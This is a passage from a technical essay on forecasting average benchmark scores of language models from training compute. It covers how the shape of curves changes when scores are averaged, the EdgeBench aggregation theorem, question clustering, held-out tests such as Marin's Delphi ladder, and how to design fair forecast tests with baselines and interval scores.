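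For example, two tasks might have midpoints at 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP, each with a steepness of 2 per factor of ten in compute. A forecaster fits a logistic curve to the average scores of small models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, first with the ceiling fixed at 100% and then with the ceiling fitted.

| Compute (FLOP) | Task A | Task B | True average | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, fitted ceiling |
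|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 11.9% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| 10²² | 50.0% | 0.2% | 25.1% | 20.6% | 25.1% |
| 10²³ | 88.1% | 1.8% | 44.9% | 48.2% | 44.9% |
| 10²⁴ | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 76.9% | 50.4% |
| 10²⁵ | 99.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 92.3% | 51.3% |
| 10²⁶ | 100.0% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 97.7% | 51.4% |

With the ceiling at 100%, a straight line fitted to the log-odds of the three averages gives a forecast of 77% for 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true average is 55%. Fitting the scores themselves by least squares gives 71%, still 16 points too high. The average rises more slowly because task A's score is already near its maximum and task B's has barely begun to rise, and the small models' averages contain no sign that task B's score will rise later.

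Fitting the ceiling makes the forecast for 10²⁴ much better but the later forecasts much worse. The curve passes exactly through all three points, but it levels off permanently where progress only pauses between the two tasks, so it never rises above 51.4%.

An identity from *EdgeBench* gives the size of the slowdown. If all tasks have the same steepness k, the average rises at the rate

dS̄/dx = k[S̄(1 − S̄) − V]

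where V is the variance of the task scores at that compute. For a single logistic curve, V would be zero. Halfway between the two midpoints, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, task A is at 95.3% and task B at 4.7%. The average is 50%, so S̄(1 − S̄) is 0.25, and V is 0.205. The average therefore rises at 9 points per factor of ten, whereas a single logistic curve with the same steepness would rise at 50.

Gaps between midpoints pull the average further from a logistic curve than a wide but even spread does. If many tasks have a steepness of 2 and their midpoints form a bell curve with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the average is a smooth S-shape close to a logistic curve with a steepness of about 1.3. A set that combines easy benchmarks with a few very hard ones is more like the two-task example.

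A single benchmark is a mixture too, because its score is an average over questions. *Item Response Scaling Laws* models ability as a log C + b, so a question with difficulty z and slope d has its midpoint at log C = (z − b)/a and a steepness of ad. On ARC-Challenge, the fitted difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.55 and the slopes 0.61, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 on BoolQ. The shape of a benchmark's curve therefore depends partly on which questions its designers included. Krajewski and colleagues make the same point, which is why they looked for a formula that works in practice instead of deriving one.

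### Power laws and the slowest task

Similarly, the average of two power laws with different exponents is not a power law. At high compute, the task with the smaller exponent accounts for most of the average error. In this invented example, one task's error rate falls with an exponent of 0.5 and the other's with an exponent of 0.1. The last column gives the average error rate's exponent, measured over the latest tenfold increase in compute.

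| Relative compute | First task's error | Second task's error | Average error | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | |
| 10 | 25.3% | 15.9% | 20.6% | 0.39 |
| 100 | 8.0% | 12.6% | 10.3% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 8.0% | 4.4% | 0.16 |

A power law fitted to the first two averages predicts an error of 1.4% at 10,000 times the compute, which is about a third of the true error. As compute increases, the second task's share of the average error grows from very little to nearly all of it.

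The remaining error on a logistic curve shrinks roughly as a power of compute near the ceiling. If the tasks' curves differ in steepness, the task with the shallowest curve eventually determines how fast the average approaches 100%.

The law that Krajewski and colleagues propose for single benchmarks, −log Q = A/C^α, doesn't hold for an average either, even if all the tasks have the same exponent. Suppose α is 0.2 for two tasks, and A/C^α is 1 for one and 4 for the other at the smallest model's compute. Their average score is 19.3% there, 30.6% with 10 times the compute and 43.8% with 100 times. Fitting the law to these three averages gives an exponent of about 0.15. The fitted law predicts 55.5% at 1,000 times the compute and 74.4% at 100,000 times, but the true averages are 57.2% and 78.8%. These forecasts are too low, while those in the two earlier examples were too high, except for the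 one with a fitted ceiling. So a forecaster can't apply the same correction to every average.

### When averaging creates a simple law

Averaging many curves of one kind can also produce a simple curve of another kind. The best-understood example is repeated attempts at the same question. If a model solves a question with probability q on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − q)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the negative logarithm of the pass rate over a whole benchmark falls roughly as a power of k. *Item Response Scaling Laws* credits the explanation to Schaeffer and colleagues, who in 2025 traced the power law to a heavy tail of extremely hard questions.

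Suppose the share of questions on a benchmark with a success probability below q is √q. Then a tenth of the questions have a success probability below 1%, and one in a hundred has a probability below 0.01%. The average success probability is one third, and the table compares the benchmark's failure rate with that of a single question with the same success probability.

| Attempts | Failure rate, one question | Failure rate, whole benchmark |
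|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27.0% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 2.8% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the benchmark's failure rate by about √10, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. As the easier questions are solved, harder ones make up a growing share of the failures. The exponent depends only on how difficulty is distributed across the questions. If q is the chance of solving a question in one attempt, and the number of questions near q = 0 is proportional to q^(b−1), the failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−b).

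The power law holds only as far as the tail of very low success probabilities extends. If no question had a success probability below 1%, failures would fall exponentially after a few hundred attempts. The experiments on repeated attempts in *Item Response Scaling Laws* excluded questions with extremely low success rates because they do little to distinguish between models, but these questions matter most for the power law.

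A mix of easy and hard questions might similarly explain why some benchmark scores follow simple laws in training compute. Krajewski and colleagues consider this explanation for their own law but leave it as an open problem.

### The aggregation theorem in EdgeBench

*EdgeBench*, which ByteDance published in July 2026, includes a theorem about when the average score across many tasks follows a single logistic curve. The theorem's horizontal axis is an agent's working time, so it doesn't directly describe how scores grow with training compute. But its requirements for combining many logistic curves into one would be the same on any axis.

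The theory treats a task as a collection of small score units, such as the individual tests that a program has to pass. Units that the agent has already completed help it to complete others. Progress therefore depends both on how much the agent has to build on and on how much is left to gain. If the completed units help the remaining ones evenly enough, the completed share y grows according to

dy / d(log t) = βy(1 − y)

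where t is working time and β is the task's speed. The solution is a logistic curve in log t. Time enters as a logarithm because the theory assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching an agent has to do.

An individual task with only a few large units will still have plateaus and jumps. According to the theorem, the average of many such tasks converges to one logistic curve if three quantities shrink toward zero as the number of tasks grows:

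- the average gap between each task's actual curve and its own logistic curve
- the average distance between the tasks' midpoints and a common midpoint, on a logarithmic scale
- the average difference between the tasks' speeds and a common speed

The proof also limits how far the average can be from a logistic curve when the midpoints differ. If every task follows its own logistic curve with the same speed β, the gap is at most β/4 times the midpoints' average distance from the common midpoint. With a speed of 2 per factor of ten and an average distance of 0.1 factors of ten (about 26% in time), the gap is at most 5 points. In the two-task example, each midpoint is 1.5 factors of ten from the center, so the limit is 75 points, which is too loose to be useful for forecasting.

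The condition on midpoints is the weak part of the argument. Adding tasks smooths out jumps but doesn't bring the midpoints together. If a developer keeps drawing tasks from the same varied pool, the average distance between the midpoints and their center settles at a fixed value above zero. The average score then converges to a smooth mixture rather than a logistic curve. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that widely scattered midpoints would have this effect, and that the fitted midpoint and steepness would then depend on the time range used for the fit.

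Its results suggest that the tasks differ a lot. After 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 had an average score of 67.4 on software tasks and 36.5 on optimization tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 43.0 on software and 14.1 on formal mathematics. These gaps could reflect different ceilings as well as different midpoints or speeds, but the theorem uses a single curve for all tasks. A logistic curve still fitted the average score across all 134 tasks with an R² of at least 0.997 for every model. The fit is useful for short forecasts, but it is weak evidence that the theorem's conditions hold, since other S-shaped curves fit about as well.

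### A good fit does not identify the curve

*EdgeBench* fitted four S-shaped curves and a straight line to average scores from runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours. The errors are root-mean-square, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Curve | Error of the fit | Steepest point, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic in log time | 0.390 | 50% |
| Cumulative bell curve in log time (probit) | 0.398 | 50% |
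| Gompertz in log time | 0.402 | 37% |
| Weibull | 0.404 | 63% |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 | none |

The straight line is clearly worse, although it has only two constants while the other curves have three. The four S-shaped curves differ by at most 0.014 points. The ByteDance researchers acknowledge that these differences are too small to decide between the curves, and they prefer the logistic because it matches their theory of how agents make progress.

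The location of the steepest point could in principle distinguish the curves, except for the logistic and the bell curve, which are both symmetric. But a forecaster can't observe that point if all the small models score below it. Even with scores on both sides, identifying the curve this way depends on the ceiling, which is usually uncertain.

Curves that nearly match over the range of the data can give quite different forecasts. The next table shows three curves that all rise to 100% and pass through 20% at 10²¹ FLOP and 50% at 10²³ FLOP. The Gompertz curve has the same formula as Krajewski and colleagues' law.

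| Compute (FLOP) | Gompertz | Logistic | Weibull | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 10²² | 34.8% | 33.3% | 32.5% | 2.3 points |
| 10²³ | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 63.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% | 7.1 points |
| 10²⁵ | 74.2% | 80.0% | 88.4% | 14.2 points |
| 10²⁶ | 82.2% | 88.9% | 97.8% | 15.5 points |

An error of one point in the measured average at 10²² is enough to make neighboring curves hard to tell apart, yet the choice of curve changes the forecast at 10²⁵ by 14 points. A forecaster can at least show this uncertainty by fitting several S-shaped curves and reporting the range of their predictions.

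The same problem arises within a single family of curves. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) fitted power laws to an image model's error rate as it trained on up to 500 million examples. Each power law levelled off at some lowest error. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted almost equally well, because a steeper power law can match the same data if it levels off at a higher error. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but the curve with an exponent of 0.40 better predicted the error between one and two billion examples.

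### Floors and ceilings

A curve for an average score needs a floor and a ceiling. The floor is 0 for chance-corrected scores and the weighted mean of the benchmarks' chance levels for raw scores. The ceiling is harder to set because it depends on how many questions are faulty. If a tenth of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. The average's ceiling is the weighted mean of the benchmarks' ceilings, so one badly flawed benchmark among 20 lowers it only slightly.

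Ignoring the ceiling matters most in long extrapolations. Suppose the true curve rises from 0 to 90%, with a midpoint at 10²² FLOP and a steepness of 1 per factor of ten. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% and fits a straight line to the log-odds at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP predicts 92% at 10²⁵, which is above the true ceiling, while the actual score would be 86%. Fitting the ceiling prevents this error only if the data include the start of the curve's final leveling off, which they don't in the two-task example.

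Alabdulmohsin and colleagues propose a flexible formula with both limits. Written for a score S instead of an error rate, and for compute instead of training examples, it is

(c − S) / (S − f)^p = bC^(−q)

where f is the chance level, c is a fitted ceiling, and b, p and q are constants. If p is 0, this is an ordinary power law that approaches the ceiling. If p is 1, it is a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. The data can therefore choose between the two or settle on something in between. In tests on image classification, translation and language tasks, the formula extrapolated more accurately than three older ones. Those tests used single tasks, and the held-out data went only twice as far as the data in the fit.

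A more recent method keeps the nominal ceiling at 100% but lets the approach to it slow down. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, first convert accuracy into a logit:

ℓ = ln[(S − f) / (1 − S)]

They then fit a power law to ℓ. If ℓ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the result would be an ordinary logistic curve. A power law lets that line bend. The fit would be ℓ = ℓ* + aC^b if it took the form that Bu and colleagues use for loss. If b is negative, ℓ levels off at ℓ*, so the formula implies a maximum accuracy below 100%. With a chance level of 25% and ℓ* = 2, for example, that maximum would be about 91%.

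On HellaSwag, Bu and colleagues found this law similar to a logistic curve with a fitted ceiling. They also applied the logit to the mean accuracy on eight common-sense and knowledge benchmarks, where guessing would give about 35%. After rescaling, the mean accuracy followed nearly the same path during training for all four model sizes, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 8 billion active parameters. This suggests that the average develops regularly as models train, but it isn't a forecast of a larger model's average, and four sizes are too few to show which formula the final scores follow.

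### Grouping questions that scale alike

If mixing different curves causes the trouble, a forecaster can separate them before fitting. *Item Response Scaling Laws* uses a separate curve for each question. Clustering-On-Difficulty, the method of Xu et al. at ByteDance, instead groups questions that respond to compute in similar ways.

The probability that a model gives to a correct answer is e^(−L), where L is its loss on that answer. A benchmark score is roughly the average of these probabilities, while a scaling law usually describes the average loss. If two questions have losses of 0.5 and 1.5, their average loss is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 36.8%, but the average of their two probabilities is 41.5%. With losses of 0.9 and 1.1, the gap is only 0.2 points. For a group of questions with similar losses, a simple law for loss therefore gives a nearly exact law for accuracy.

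The method has five steps:

1. Each small model attempts every question 100 times. The pass rates, listed from the smallest model to the largest, describe how the question responds to scale.
2. An algorithm groups questions with similar lists and sets aside those that fit nowhere.
3. For each group, the researchers fit S = g + (1 − g)·exp(−aC^(−b) − c), where g is the floor and c lowers the ceiling.
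4. They drop groups that barely improve or have an implausibly low ceiling, and average the forecasts for the rest, weighted by size.
5. A smooth rising curve converts this average into a score on the full benchmark. It passes through 0 and 100%, and existing models such as Qwen2-72B help to fix its shape.

The last step is needed because some questions show no usable trend. The predictable groups contained 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 53% of those in BIG-Bench Hard.

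Xu et al. used eight small models to predict a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks. Their average error was 1.55 points, and their largest error on any benchmark was 2.68. The average error was 3.10 points for a direct fit to each whole benchmark, 5.17 for a broken power law, and 5.29 for a two-stage fit through loss. An equally weighted average of Xu et al.'s eight forecasts was off by at most 1.55 points, and by less if some forecasts were too high and others too low.

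The researchers also tested what the floor and ceiling contribute. The table gives the errors for the 70-billion-parameter model, in percentage points.

| Formula for each group | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor and ceiling | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Fitted floor, ceiling at 100% | 4.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Floor at 0, fitted ceiling | 11.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Floor at 0, ceiling at 100% | 8.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

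The floor and the ceiling both help, but the floor helps more. A fitted ceiling with the wrong floor is worse than no fitted ceiling, probably because fitting the ceiling then distorts the curve to offset the error in the floor.

All these comparisons use the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the winning combination might do worse on a new one. The result also depends on the grouping algorithm. With four alternatives, the average error was between 2.5 and 3.4 points, about the same as for the direct fit. The method also takes a lot of compute, since eight small models with 100 attempts each produce 800 answers to every question.

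Xu et al. group questions within each benchmark. To forecast an average over many benchmarks, a developer could instead pool the questions from all of them before grouping, as long as each question keeps its weight in the average. Small benchmarks would then benefit from similar questions in other benchmarks, but no published test shows whether pooling works better.

Groups may not carry over perfectly to a different kind of model. Xu et al. reused their groups for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters (here 32 billion) for each token. The average error over seven benchmarks doubled to 3.11 points, still lower than the direct fit's 3.95. However, the largest error, 8.11 points on the programming benchmark MBPP, was slightly higher than the direct fit's largest error of 7.86.

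## How the fits are tested on larger and later models

Several curves can fit the same small models but give very different predictions for a large one, so a forecast needs testing on models outside the fit. A developer with a ladder of models, trained with the same recipe at increasing scales, can fit the formula to the smaller ones and predict the largest one's score. Because the recipe is fixed, this tests only how well the formula extrapolates with scale. Outsiders can fit published results from many developers and predict the scores of models released later. Those models can differ in scale, training data, architecture and post-training (everything that follows pretraining) all at once, so it is unclear which of these caused a prediction error.

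A developer about to pay for a large training run mostly needs to know how well a fit predicts larger models in the same ladder. Someone forecasting the industry needs the test on later models, because a formula that exactly predicts the largest model in one ladder can still be far off for next year's releases.

### Larger runs of one recipe

Researchers measure how far a fit extrapolates in two ways. Some divide the target model's compute by that of the largest small model used for the fit, and others divide it by the total compute of all the small models. For Krajewski and colleagues' largest target, these ratios are 6.7 and about 1.1. For Bhagia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, they are about 80 and 32.

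The table always uses the largest model in the fit. It includes the loss forecast for Delphi, a ladder of models trained by the open research project Marin. The source is Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the information page for one of the models.

| Study | Largest fitted model (FLOP) | Held-out run (FLOP) | Factor | Held-out runs | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
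| Gadre and colleagues | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.7 to 7.6 × 10²¹ | 24 to 32 | 4 | Average of 17 tasks | 0.05% to 3.6% of the error rate |
| Chen, Vegesna and colleagues | – | – | 8 | 1 | Average of 22 tasks | 0.3 corrected points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, pilot | 5.6 × 10²¹ | up to 3.8 × 10²² | up to 6.7 | 10 | Average of 10 benchmarks | 1.2 corrected points |
| Krajewski and colleagues, main test | 5.6 × 10²¹ | up to 3.8 × 10²² | up to 6.7 | 10 | 12 single benchmarks | 2.0 points |
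| Bhagia and colleagues | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 1.7 and 3.9 × 10²³ | 80 and 200 | 2 | 8 single benchmarks | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| Llama 3 | 10²² | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3,800 | 1 | ARC-Challenge | Slightly too low |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, standard fit | 10²² | 10²³ | 10 | 1 | GSM8K | 12 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, with hints | 10²⁰ | 10²³ | 1,000 | 1 | GSM8K | 3 points |
| Marin Community, Delphi | 3 × 10²⁰ | 10²³ | 333 | 1 | Loss | 0.2% |

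The factor for Llama 3 applies only to the first stage. For the second stage, Meta's curve from loss to accuracy also used Llama 2 models. The largest of these had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the curve included that model, the second stage extrapolated by a factor of about 45 in compute.

No test of an average score extrapolates by more than a factor of about 32. The longer extrapolations predict a loss or scores on single benchmarks. The nearest substitute is the average of Bhagia and colleagues' eight forecasts, and that average would have missed by somewhere between 0.8 and 4.2 points.

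The error depends less on how far a fit extrapolates than on whether the quantity it predicts had already begun to change in the small models. A standard fit to GSM8K scores missed by 12 points when extrapolating by a factor of 10, while the Delphi loss forecast was almost exact at a factor of 333.

### Delphi

The Delphi ladder has 81 small runs for the fit and seven held-out runs: three at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The team published its forecast for the largest run before training it. This is usually described as a 300-fold extrapolation in compute, but the exact factor depends on how one measures the small runs. *Meta Models* (2026) gives their largest budget as 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which makes the factor 333. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) gives 3.64 × 10²⁰, which makes it about 275. Neither factor accounts for the total compute of the 81 small runs, which would be about a twelfth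 of the largest run's if they averaged 10²⁰ FLOP each.

An error of 0.2% is excellent, but it comes from a single run. A method whose errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1% would still come within 0.2% about one time in six.

The other held-out runs suggest that Delphi's typical error was larger. Across all seven, *Meta Models* reports a mean error of 0.0182 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) for the team's forecast. That is 0.6% to 0.9% of a loss between 2 and 3 nats. A standard formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, fitted to the same 81 runs, had a mean error of 0.149 nats, about eight times as large. Accurate loss forecasts this far beyond the fitted runs therefore depend on the method as well as on a clean ladder.

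The best method in that comparison used a neural network to correct the standard formula and had a mean error of 0.0093 nats. Its error was only 0.005 to 0.006 at the two lower budgets, but 0.032 on the largest run. If the team's 0.2% refers to the same loss, the team's own law missed by only about 0.005 on that run, which matters most. The network still has the lower average error over the seven runs, but six of those are the smaller ones.

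The team also forecast MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K in two stages. The first stage uses compute to predict a continuous measure, such as the log-probability of an answer or the bits per byte of a solution. The second uses a sigmoid to convert that measure into a score. The team fitted the sigmoid to outside models because Delphi's accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP. The Marin Community page describes this method but gives no forecast errors for the three benchmarks.

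When van Adrichem and colleagues rebuilt the method for GSM8K, their forecasts were poor if the largest model was far beyond the fitted ones, even with outside models in the second stage. So although the ladder supports an almost perfect loss forecast at a factor of 333, forecasts from it were little help in predicting that the largest model would solve a quarter of the GSM8K problems.

Marin has since published loss forecasts for different architectures. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters came within 1% of its forecast. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports the same for a second such model, with 67 billion parameters. It adds that the team avoided large changes to the next model's design so as not to give up this evidence of stability. These results are encouraging, but the developers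 chose the recipes partly because they were predictable.

The next model has 535 billion parameters, with 23 billion active for each token, and finished pretraining on November 5, 2026. Its forecast relied on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance, because the team intended to improve the model during the run. This makes the test weaker, because a better result than predicted could mean that the improvements worked or that the scaling law was wrong, and we can't tell which from the final loss alone.

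### Later models from many developers

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test on later models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 5,000 existing model evaluations and ran about 2,000 more. The six benchmarks were IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro. Most of the models had been post-trained.

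The researchers wanted to know how high a score developers can reach from a base model with a given amount of pretraining compute, so they fitted the 98th percentile of scores instead of the mean. They used a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, with a fitted floor and ceiling.

To make the curve follow the 98th percentile, the fit uses pinball loss, which penalizes misses unequally. A model that scores one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the loss, and one that scores a point below it adds 0.02. One model above the curve therefore counts as much as 49 models the same distance below it.

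Zhang and colleagues grouped the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering each quarter through March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. They compared models only at levels of compute that both periods covered, so the test measures change over time, not extrapolation to larger models.

If the curve holds, 98% of the newer models should score on or below it. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more new models scored above the curve than expected, especially in the earliest test. In mathematics, the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising.

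Coming within two points of the 98% target is a looser test than it sounds. The share of models at or below the curve can't exceed 100%, so it can never be more than two points too high. If the share is 96%, then 4% of models beat the curve, twice as many as intended. Coverage also doesn't measure how far above the curve those models scored.

A constant for each benchmark, which ignores compute, had an average coverage error of 3.6 points on the later models, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. The sigmoid's pinball loss was about 21% lower. Using compute improved the predictions, but a forecaster who ignored it would not have done very badly over one quarter and within a familiar range of model sizes.

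For a base model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% |
| MuSR | 53.5% |
| GPQA | 42.4% |
| Mean | 59.8% |

The mean in the last row isn't an attainable average score, because different models may set the record on different benchmarks. Suppose half of all developers tune their models for mathematics and score 80% there and 40% on following instructions, while the other half do the reverse. The attainable score is 80% on each benchmark, but every model averages 60%. Forecasting an attainable average requires averaging each model's scores before fitting the percentile.

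### Forecasts for January 2026

In a backtest, a forecaster who already knows roughly what happened can choose a method that fits it. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues also published real forecasts for about a year ahead, based on release date and Elo. They distinguished agents with simple supporting software from agents with the best software available.

The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified in January 2026 was 54% with a simple agent and 87% with the best. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored about 74% with a minimal agent on the benchmark's public leaderboard, about 20 points above the forecast for simple agents. Anthropic's own result for the model was 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast for the best agents. The gap between simple and sophisticated agents was therefore about 7 points instead of the predicted 33.

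The forecasts for Cybench were 55% and 66%. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 76% of the challenges it attempted, with ten tries at each. That suggests the forecasts were too low, though the score would have been lower with a single try. The forecast of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, is harder to check because scores depend heavily on the time limit and number of attempts.

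Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out recent advances in inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. The results for simple agents and on Cybench fit this warning, but the forecast for the best agents on SWE-Bench Verified does not. That forecast was near the top of the scale, where a few faulty problems can hold scores down.

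Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* graded a survey whose participants had predicted scores on five benchmarks related to AI research, and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate. A survey median is hard for a formula to beat because people can allow for news that no fitted curve includes, such as a new training method.

### What breaks the link between compute and scores

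A ladder's formula is valid for one recipe, and training compute is only one of the things that determine a finished model's score. Post-training is the clearest example of another. Zhang and colleagues found that base models score close to the level attainable with post-training on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. A formula fitted to base models would therefore be roughly right about a finished model's knowledge scores but predict much too low a score in mathematics. The error in the average score would depend on how many benchmarks of each kind the average includes. Base models trained with more compute also often scored lower than smaller ones from other families, whereas the best scores after post-training rose much more steadily with compute.

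A model can also score higher without additional training if it uses more compute at inference, by writing a long chain of reasoning or making many attempts. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only until they use as much compute per task as they did in training from models that keep improving well past that amount. For models that keep improving, there is no natural point at which to stop and record a benchmark score, so a forecast means little unless it specifies the inference budget. If a model scores 40% with 10,000 tokens per problem and 60% with a million, a forecast of 50% is 10 points too high for the smaller budget and 10 points too low for the larger one.

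Training recipes also improve. According to Hall, a model trained with the older Delphi recipe would in theory need 6.7 times the compute to match Marin's 129-billion-parameter model. On a benchmark where ten times the compute adds 10 points, the newer recipe would add about 8 points at equal compute, which is more than most of the errors in the table above.

A forecaster could correct for this by multiplying compute by an efficiency factor, but the factor may depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster who applied the small-model factor to the large model would miss nearly all of the efficiency gain.

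### When loss and capability change at different times

OpenAI's loss data show a recent break in trend. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham, at the evaluation group METR, fitted a bent line to these data, and in their fit the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Extending the earlier trend would have overestimated the loss by about 0.07 nats after six months, an error equal to about three years of progress at the old rate.

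The horizontal axis is time, however, so a sudden increase in compute could produce the bend even if the relationship between compute and loss hasn't changed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, so both scale and better recipes contributed. OpenAI would have to publish the models' training compute for anyone to determine how much each contributed. Until then, the episode is evidence against forecasting loss from dates, but little evidence for or against forecasting it from compute.

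Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several trends to four capability metrics and compared how well each trend predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Those models began to appear in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly.

When the loss began falling faster in 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index and another capability index showed no matching change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could predict text better without gaining as much from long reasoning.

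A two-stage forecast that used a link between loss and scores fitted to older models would have been wrong in both periods. It would have missed the gains from reasoning and later predicted a surge in scores that doesn't appear in the indices. This conclusion is tentative because OpenAI measured the loss only on its own code and the new trend is less than a year old.

### How a test can flatter a forecast

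Choosing the benchmarks or the compute cutoff after seeing the results makes a method look better than it is, even when the choice is reasonable. For example, van Adrichem and colleagues limited their main comparison to cases with scores both at zero and above it, and put the excluded cases in an appendix. Applying this rule requires the target's score, which a developer wouldn't have beforehand. They also disclosed that they chose a correction to one of their methods after noticing a problem with one model family. The correction cut the method's error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, and they present it as a possible fix that needs further testing.

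A method can predict one or two held-out runs well by luck, and its forecast intervals can look reliable by luck too. If its 95% intervals really contain the result only 80% of the time, three independent runs will still all fall inside them 51% of the time (0.8³). It takes 14 such runs to bring that probability below 5%. Repeating the target run from a new random starting point or adding benchmarks doesn't help much, because the results share any error in the scaling law.

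Many papers also omit a simple baseline. A 2-point error is impressive if the average rose by 20 points between the largest small model and the target, and worthless if it rose by 2, because predicting no change would have done as well. A skill score makes the comparison explicit:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' sigmoid has a skill of 0.21 relative to a constant, measured by pinball loss. Delphi's loss forecast has a skill of 0.88 relative to the standard formula. The baselines differ, so the two scores can't be compared.

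Most of the forecasts in the table are single numbers without intervals. A developer deciding whether to pay for an expensive training run needs to know whether the range around a 60% forecast is 58% to 62% or 45% to 75%.

### A fair test

A fair test of a forecast for an average score could work as follows.

1. Before the target run starts, the forecasters publish the benchmarks, their weights, the prompts, the inference budget and the rule for excluding small models. They also publish the formula and its predictions. Marin's public loss forecasts show that this is practical.
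2. They predict the average and each benchmark, with a 90% interval for every number. If the developers change the recipe during the run, they keep the original forecast and publish a revised one beside it.
3. The targets have about 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and come from several recipes with a ladder each. Each recipe counts as one independent test.
4. Two baselines use the same small models. One predicts that the target will score the same as the largest of them, and the other extends a straight line through the scores of the largest few against the logarithm of compute.
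5. The forecasters test the base model first and the finished model later, at the same inference budget. The difference measures what post-training added, which a formula based on pretraining compute can't be expected to predict.
6. For models from other developers, they fit only results published before a fixed date and score every later model that meets a stated rule, including those that do badly.
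7. They report errors in percentage points with their direction, next to the errors of the baselines.

The intervals need their own score, since a forecaster could otherwise make them so wide that they never fail. For a 90% interval from l to u, a standard choice is

score = (u − l) + 20 × (distance of the result outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. If the average turns out to be 63%, an interval from 50% to 60% scores 70, which is its width of 10 plus 20 times the 3 points by which it missed. An interval from 45% to 65% contains the result, so it scores only its width, 20. An interval from 0 to 100% always contains the result but scores 100. The multiplier of 20 is 2 divided by 0.1, the share of cases the interval is meant to miss. This choice gives forecasters no reason to state more or less confidence than they have.
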